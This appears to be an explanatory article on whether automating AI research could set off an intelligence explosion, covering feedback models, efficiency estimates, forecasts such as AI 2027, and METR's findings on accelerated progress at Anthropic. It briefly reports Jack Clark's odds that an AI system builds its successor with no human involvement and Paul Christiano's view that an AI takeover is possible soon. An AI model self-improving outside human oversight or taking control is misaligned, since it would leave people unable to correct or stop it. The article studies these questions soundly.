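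The 1.31 converts longer time horizons into tasks that AI takes over. Tadepalli used the time people take on METR's test tasks to estimate how much work time goes into tasks of increasing length. He concludes that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. That estimate relies on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. If he includes every task longer than one hour, the 1.31 falls to 0.52 and each doubling automates only 30 percent. The return for capability is then about 1.4, much lower but still above 1.

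To allow for such uncertainties, he ran 200,000 simulations with different inputs.

| | Baseline | Median simulation | 95% range | Above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return for capability | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Return for efficiency | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| The lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

An explosion occurs in 49 percent of the simulations. In another 37 percent, capability improves fast enough but efficiency doesn't. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent isn't the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs.

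The model also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training new models, and counts only the chips that run AI researchers. It therefore can't show whether a shortage of computing power for experiments and training would stop an explosion. Other simplifications make an explosion look less likely. The model assumes that people always keep some of the tasks, and it treats an AI with far better research judgement than any person as only a more efficient worker.

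### A loop that is too weak now can strengthen later

Cunningham and colleagues find the feedback too weak, while Tadepalli finds it strong enough about half the time. These results don't contradict each other, because they apply to different stages of AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much research a better AI model has added since early 2025. Tadepalli calculates what eventually happens if recent rates of improvement continue, once AI supplies nearly all of the research labour.

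Suppose AI supplies a tenth of research labour and can do enough of the tasks that people aren't a bottleneck. If AI becomes twice as efficient, total labour rises by 10 percent. Once AI supplies nearly all of the labour, the same improvement almost doubles the total. In Tadepalli's model, the strength of the feedback is therefore the return for efficiency multiplied by AI's share of the labour.

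| AI's share of research labour | Strength of feedback (it sustains itself above 1) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 50% | 0.54 |
| 90% | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1.06 |

With his central estimate of 1.07, the feedback passes the threshold only when AI supplies more than about 93 percent of the labour. A company could automate half of its research and see no self-sustaining acceleration, even if an explosion would follow later. The model doesn't predict when AI will reach that share, and until then progress may have to depend on growth in staff and chips.

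The long-run result, unlike the estimate for today, assumes that efficiency and capability will keep responding to research at the same rates indefinitely, even though the data behind those rates cover little more than a decade.

### How fast are algorithms improving?

Both calculations depend on how quickly algorithmic efficiency grows, and researchers disagree widely about this. The table gives estimates collected in the two papers or derived from their figures.

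| What researchers measured | Gain in efficiency per year |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, counting only changes that help equally at every scale | 1.1 times |
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5 times |
| Image recognition | 2.5 times |
| Training a model to the level of GPT-2, 2019 to 2026 | 2.5 times |
| Pretraining, across 231 language models | 2.7 times |
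| Running open-weight models at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2 times |
| The whole of AI development, including work after pretraining | 3.5 or 10 times |

The estimates disagree partly because some cover pretraining alone, while the highest two include later training and other improvements. Progress can look even faster when measured by price, since the price of reaching a fixed score has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. But prices also reflect cheaper hardware, companies' pricing decisions and their choice to spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run.

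A different estimate of efficiency growth can reverse the first paper's conclusion. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, r rises from 1 to about 2.1, and each ECI point has to add only 7 percent to research effort, so the estimated 9 percent would be enough. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year, each point has to add about 42 percent.

But the tenfold figure is hard to fit with the rest of the calculation. Training compute has grown about 4.5-fold a year. If each 2.72-fold gain in compute or efficiency adds 6.5 points, the best score should rise by about 17 points a year with threefold annual growth in efficiency, and by about 25 with tenfold growth. The observed rise is 14 to 16. Perhaps each gain adds only about 4 points, which would explain the observed rise, but then the requirement goes back up to 12 percent and the feedback is again too weak. Training compute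 may also have grown more slowly in recent years, when companies published little about it.

In Tadepalli's simulations, the rate of efficiency growth alone accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. An explosion occurs in 85 percent of the fifth of simulations with the fastest growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest. His central estimate also depends on his judgement about how to weight four figures. He gives half the weight to the figure for running open-weight models and a sixth to each of the other three, including a very low one of 1.1. Leaving out the 1.1 would raise the return for efficiency from 1.07 to about 1.26.

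The growth of research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left such growth out because they didn't know how much of the budget it represented. Including it would lower r, unless algorithms had also improved faster.

### Naam's case for a larger gap

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science-fiction writer, thinks the feedback is much further from the threshold. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated in September 2026 that it would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The estimate based on spending gives a similar gap. If running AI takes a tenth of the research budget, each ECI point adds 1.5 to 3 percent, a tenth to a fifth of the required 15 percent.

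Naam relies partly on OpenAI's records of how often its models needed human help with research tasks. The models succeeded without help on 86 percent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they reached 80 percent success on tasks of about 15 minutes. Extrapolating from METR's tests and ECI scores, Naam would have expected GPT-5.6 Sol to reach that rate on tasks of about four hours, 16 times as long. He acknowledges that the tasks differ, but concludes that real research is much harder than the benchmarks suggest.

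The results for July were similar to the average for the whole period. If this means AI has barely improved at doing real research alone, Tadepalli has overestimated the return for capability by assuming that time horizons grow as fast on research tasks as on METR's tests. But researchers may have given newer models harder work, which would hide an improvement. AI can also speed up research without working alone.

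Naam also argues that AI research has diminishing returns. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion with an economic model in which ideas for AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the return to research already accounts for ideas getting harder to find and can still exceed 1.

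According to the same article, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where models failed at simple sums in 2023 but produced a claimed solution to a famous open problem in 2026. He argues that persistence and plenty of easy progress could produce a similar jump in AI research. Naam also expects AI to become superhuman in fields where computers can check the answers, so he and Patel disagree mainly about how much of AI research can be checked that way.

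His argument that progress showed no sign of accelerating has held up less well. In November, after his essay was published, METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled. METR also found that Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

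Sceptics have criticised Anthropic's redactions and pointed out that its spending on computing has grown even faster than its models' abilities, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI. Even if METR is right that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up, progress might not keep accelerating if Anthropic stopped adding chips. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR wasn't confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about bottlenecks several times.

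### Which measurements would settle it?

AI companies already hold much of the missing information.

| Missing measurement | What it would help determine | Who could publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024 | How fast algorithms are improving | AI companies |
| Computation needed to run the best models at a fixed level of performance | The return for efficiency | AI companies; outside researchers for open-weight models |
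| Research spending on staff, experiments, data and running AI | The return to research, and how much AI labour adds | AI companies |
| Research tasks, the time they take and how far AI has automated them | The return for capability | AI companies |
| Research output with older and newer models, in randomised trials | Whether one ECI point adds 15 percent | AI companies, with outside evaluators |
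| Gains from the same algorithm in small and large models | Whether progress would continue on fixed hardware | AI companies; universities for smaller models |

Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only the totals. With the full list, Tadepalli could measure automation directly instead of inferring it from the length of METR's test tasks.

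Randomised experiments like the one Ho and Whitfill proposed are costly. Cunningham and colleagues suggest two cheaper options, which are to run such experiments with AI labour in place of people, or to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The managers would be guessing, but few estimates of any kind currently come from people who know the budgets.

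Companies will want to keep some of this secret. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic removed METR's analysis of several possible bottlenecks from the published report. But publishing a yearly rate of efficiency growth would reveal far less about a company's methods than describing them would. An outside evaluator could check the underlying data and publish only the rate.

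## How have predictions fared, and what do forecasters now expect?

People have been giving dates for superhuman machines since the 1960s, so some of the forecasts have already come due.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

| Forecast | Due | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1965): an ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | Failed |
| Vinge (1993): the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023 | Can't be scored yet |
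| Vinge (1993): superhuman intelligence itself | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil (2005): a supercomputer as powerful as a brain | 2010 | About a year late |
| Kurzweil (2005): the same power for $1,000 | About 2020 | Failed |
| Kurzweil (2005): a computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open, on course |
| Kurzweil (2005): the singularity | 2045 | Open, behind on hardware |

Good wrote that people would more probably than not build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Even today's models don't meet his definition.

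Vinge expected people to have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, by 2023. He would be right about that even if a company built such a system in 2028, provided it used the chips and methods of 2023. He also wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence were actually created before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not yet ended.

Kurzweil estimated that a brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Japan's K computer reached that speed in 2011. His price forecast was less accurate. He expected $1,000 to buy that speed by 2020, but a $699 graphics card that year performed about 3 × 10¹³ calculations per second, so $1,000 bought less than one percent of what he had expected. Counting the less precise arithmetic that neural networks can use narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

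In the Turing test, judges converse by text and try to tell a machine from a person. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that people in five-minute conversations took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time. Kurzweil's $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires two-hour interviews and is still unsettled. Kurzweil may win, but he expected engineers to learn how to build such a machine from brain scans. The programs that now imitate people learned from text instead. Passing the test wouldn't show that a machine could improve AI.

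Kurzweil's prediction of "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability" in 2045 is open to interpretation, but his hardware forecast is more specific. He expected $1,000 to buy about 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s, which he estimated was roughly the capacity of all human brains combined. To reach that from the graphics card of 2020, computing power per dollar would have to double about every seven months. Even the steepest part of his own chart shows only one doubling a year. Better software could make up some of the difference.

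### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which a fictional company automates its coding and then its research. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by co-author Scott Alexander, puts the intelligence explosion in mid-2027 and superintelligence by early 2028. Alexander defends Kokotajlo's record by pointing to an earlier post with predictions for the years to 2026, which Alexander thinks reads like a slightly garbled history of what happened.

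The group marked its own work in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over the nearest American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

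Overall, the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, but seven of them concern computing power, which the group didn't want to dominate the score. Progress on time horizons was on schedule compared with the group's model, but a third too slow compared with a graph it had originally published, which contained an error.

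At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so it moved the dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The group's scenario predicts that AI will speed up AI software research 1.9 times by the end of 2026. The group marked this prediction down, but it now looks more accurate. METR's November findings imply that AI sped up progress at Anthropic about 1.8 times, with wide uncertainty.

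In the discussion thread *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, one of the scenario's authors says it was faster than their median forecast but close to the year most of them considered most likely, 2027 or 2028. Another participant replies that choosing the most likely next event at every step makes a scenario too fast. For example, if a project has three steps, each with a 60 percent chance of taking three months and a 40 percent chance of taking twelve, a scenario built this way lasts nine months. The chance that all three steps go quickly is only 22 percent, and the most likely total is 18 months.

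The group has since moved its dates in both directions, by enough within a year to show that they are very uncertain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), its December update, moved the median date for fully automated coding three to five years later. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), relaying a report in *The Guardian*, gives the new dates as the early 2030s for automated coding and 2034 for superintelligence. By the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his own median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts slightly. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment of Anthropic, it published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

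### Forecasts that were too slow

Many forecasters have also expected too little progress. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys a regular panel of AI experts, compared their forecasts with recent results on AI benchmarks. The institute concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Benchmark scores can rise faster than usefulness, so this is weaker evidence about how well AI does research.

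*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR staff member, describes a similar mistake about 2026. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, so the author no longer found it plausible that agents would end the year still failing half the time at 24-hour tasks.

One wrong assumption spoiled an otherwise careful 2020 forecast of advanced AI by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy. She based the forecast on the computation she thought training such a system would need. In a retrospective quoted in a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander finds that she predicted spending and chip prices well. But she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year, and he puts the true figure at 200 percent. Over five years, that is the difference between a 3.7-fold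 gain and a 243-fold gain. Cotra had relied on a study of an old image-recognition task, where researchers had already made the easy improvements. The rate of algorithmic progress is still disputed, but most recent estimates are well above hers.

The same forecasters can overestimate AI progress on one measure and underestimate it on another. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses an AI Digest survey. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, when the actual score was 81 percent, but underestimated the combined revenue of leading AI companies by about half.

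### What researchers and forecasters expect after automation

Forecasting when AI will match human researchers is different from forecasting whether progress will then accelerate. Field and colleagues asked about both in interviews with 25 people: seven current and four former employees of leading AI companies, nine academics, three people from other companies and two from nonprofits. Seventeen described a path from better coding to automated research. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth.

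Current employees of the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while more of the academics saw major obstacles. Each group's culture could bias its views. Academics told the interviewers that their culture rewards scepticism and that talk of an explosion could harm their reputations, while company researchers said their leaders encouraged the discussion.

Of the 20 who gave a clear answer about deployment, half expected companies to keep research-capable models for internal use. The abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25. Field developed the themes alone, and an AI model sorted the answers for the charts, so small differences between groups mean little.

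One company researcher planned on time horizons doubling every four months and thought they would reach 40 hours after about five more doublings. From August 2025, that would take until April 2027. If Todd's estimate for Mythos Preview is right, a model reached 40 hours a year earlier.

METR's pilot survey *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute, questioned eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. It asked how likely it was that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The survey measured this growth by how much more computing power the old algorithms would need to match a newer model.

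| Condition | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

Since the two years must end before 2029, progress would have to average three times the old pace from the start of 2027 at the latest. If AI won at month-long projects, the two groups' forecasts would move closer together, mainly because the superforecasters would revise theirs. The groups differed much more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, the experts' median probability was above 18 percent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 percent. METR warns that the sample was small and that some answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

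Forecasts from people close to the industry are now much higher. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that an AI system will build its own successor with no human involvement at about 30 percent by 2027 and roughly 60 percent by the end of 2028. This could happen without the successor arriving faster than the model before it, so his figures aren't probabilities of an explosion. Clark also has a stake in Anthropic.

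After METR's November report, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 was somewhat below 50 percent. He thought some people were overreacting by expecting superintelligence that year. According to Mowshowitz, Paul Christiano, who had long argued that progress would be gradual, now expects very rapid progress very soon, considers an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months, and wants a pause.

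### The September 2026 paper

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest recent case for taking the possibility seriously. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as four people who list affiliations with companies that develop AI: Jakub Pachocki at OpenAI, Eric Horvitz at Microsoft, and Clark and Anton Korinek at Anthropic. These companies could benefit from the impression that AI is about to become extremely powerful, but the paper also asks governments to consider making AI companies report how far they have automated their research.

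The authors are most confident about automation. They write that AI is on track to do most, and possibly all, AI research and development within a few years. They say only that an explosion "could" follow, describe the evidence as preliminary and mixed, and give no probability. They think the feedback is still too weak for an explosion but is probably approaching the threshold.

Their date for automation comes from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that a model completes only half the time. If the trend since 2024 continues, they calculate, AI will complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. Opus 4.6's horizon was 12 hours in February 2026. Doubling every three months would bring that to almost four years of full-time work by June 2028, while doubling every four months would bring it to about nine months,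 and doubling every seven months to about five weeks.

Chan and colleagues then calculate what could happen after full automation. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and so a return to research of about 1.4. Each doubling of software efficiency would then take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace would rise tenfold after about 17 months, so a year of progress at today's pace would take five weeks.

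That calculation leaves out shortages of computing power and data. Ho and Whitfill's correction for computing power brought all their estimates below 1. A λ of 1.40 also means that twice as many researchers make progress more than twice as fast, whereas duplicated effort would have the opposite effect. With Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6 and the same return to research, the tenfold rise takes about three years. On the other hand, the calculation starts at today's pace and leaves out any initial jump from the new workforce. The authors estimate that OpenAI's chips could run at least two million expert-level AI researchers, if each needed no more computing power than today's models.

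### Why the forecasts differ

Forecasters often disagree because they are predicting different events.

| Source | What counts |
|---|---|
| METR's pilot survey | Six years of progress in two |
| Chan and colleagues | Years of progress in months or less |
| Field and colleagues | Exponential growth that eventually needs no people |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Ability that becomes infinite in a finite time |

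Some forecasters in METR's survey expected progress to triple in speed. They would be right if it tripled and then held steady, but that would not be an explosion in Cunningham's sense. About half of Tadepalli's simulations lead to an explosion, but they don't predict when it would happen.

People who agree that AI could replace human researchers can still disagree about what would slow progress. In METR's survey, the experts thought the pace of progress would more likely than not triple if a panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, while some superforecasters were much more sceptical. Computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 of Field's interviews, and data in five. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report,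 told *The Guardian* that inertia in the real world would delay complete social change. Such inertia is a good reason to doubt that society would change rapidly, but it would slow research inside an AI company less.

Forecasters also choose between extending trends and modelling their causes. Extending the trend in time horizons can give a date when AI will be able to do month-long projects, but it can't show how much faster research will go after that. A model can include that feedback, but it requires more guesses. The AI Futures Project's move to later dates in December 2025 came mainly from changes to its model of automated research, and less from new evidence.
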